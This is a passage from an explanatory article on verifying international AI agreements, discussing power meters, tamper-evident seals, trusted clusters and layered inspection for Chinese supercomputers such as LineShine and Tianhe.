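Power sensors are simpler. They measure the electricity that chips or cabinets use over time, and inspectors estimate the computation from it:

**operations = average power × time × operations per joule**

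The number of operations per joule varies a great deal with the type of work. LineShine performed about 52 billion operations per joule in its 64-bit TOP500 test. In the mixed-precision test it performed 3.6 times as many operations a second, so it would have reached about 190 billion per joule if it drew similar power. The same meter reading could therefore come from a given amount of simulation or from several times as much 16-bit arithmetic. Inspectors could list the possible explanations and ask the operator to show results that fit one of them.

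Ruling out a large training run would require precise accounting of the computing done. LineShine at 20 per cent utilisation could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP of training in a year. If the operator could not account for 5 per cent of that, the missing 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's training needed. The RAND paper predicts significant error in measurements from outside, and utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the job. Power sensors are therefore better suited to detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP or more on LineShine than to enforcing the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

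The pattern of power use over time adds some information, because training repeats the same kinds of steps and a sensor might detect the rhythm. In the largest RATrain experiment, each step took 149 seconds on the Tianhe processors. But simulations also advance in repeated steps, and many scientific jobs now include training. Scientists train models of the forces between atoms on LineShine, and Dongarra also describes a drug search that combined reinforcement learning with simulations on 20,480 nodes for 22.6 hours. A method that could only separate "AI" from "simulation" would flag both of these jobs, so inspectors would need to know which model the machine was training and how much computation had gone into it.

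### Seals, cameras and access to the hall

Recorders and meters are useful only if inspectors know that nobody has disconnected or changed them. Tamper-evident enclosures are visibly damaged when somebody opens them, and cameras record who comes near. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies nuclear agreements, already uses tamper-evident cameras, so tamper evidence is the most mature technology in the group. It proves that the equipment is still as the inspectors left it, but doesn't show what the computer does. Enclosures that keep people out are much harder to make.

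Sealing an entire supercomputer would be impractical because engineers have to replace broken parts. If each chip in the Sunway successor failed once in ten years, they would have to replace about 27 a day. Inspectors would do better to seal their own devices and use cameras and repair records to track the rest of the machine.

Monitoring LineShine would take a manageable number of devices. Dongarra's figures imply that it has about 90 cabinets, each with up to 256 nodes. One power meter per cabinet would give a rough total. A meter on each processor would be more precise but would take about 45,000 devices. Recording every port on every node would mean watching about 180,000 connections. Those are large numbers for one site, but a scheme for the world's commercial AI chips would need millions of devices.

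Inspectors would need to enter the hall at least once to install the equipment, and they would need plans of the wiring and power supply to confirm that it covered the whole machine. They would then have to return to read the devices and check the seals. The host would also need assurance that the devices could not be used for spying. The host could take apart a random sample of them, keep all of them off the internet and insist that all readings stay on the site.

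The analysis could take place in what the paper calls a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that the inspectors supply and guard. The host would control the room around it and check everything that left. If the only output were "pass" or "fail", very little secret information could leave with the inspectors. LineShine's managers might accept this for their civilian work. At a military site, the recorders could also copy traffic from weapons simulations, and the host would have to trust its control of the room completely.

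### Combining several layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using several methods at once so that a mistake in one does not ruin the whole inspection. It describes six layers: functions inside chips, network recorders, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each could be used to check the declared uses of computers and to look for undeclared ones.

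If three independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 87.5 per cent. On an NUDT machine the methods would not be fully independent, because the university would have designed the chips and would employ the engineers and control the building. Network recorders and power sensors supplied by inspectors would depend less on NUDT than its chips' signatures would. Foreign intelligence would depend on it even less, but its results are harder to show to other countries.

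Staff are a weaker source of information about violations in an army than in a company. The RAND paper notes that large AI projects involve hundreds of people who might report a violation, and counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4 outside Microsoft. A military project could use a smaller team under orders, and its members would have much more to fear from speaking to foreigners. A team of nine built the system that runs language models on the Tianhe processor. Training a frontier model would take more people, but an army that started from a published model might need few of them.

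LineShine is the best candidate for several layers of monitoring. Its declared operator is civilian, many of its users publish their results, and inspectors could add meters without redesigning the LX2. For a Tianhe machine on NUDT's campus, inspectors would depend mostly on outside devices and intelligence. All the devices would have to be in a hall that the operator had declared. The RAND paper estimates a system's overall chance of detecting a violation from its weakest part. If foreign governments had only a small chance of finding an undeclared cluster on a PLA base, better meters in Shenzhen would not raise that chance.
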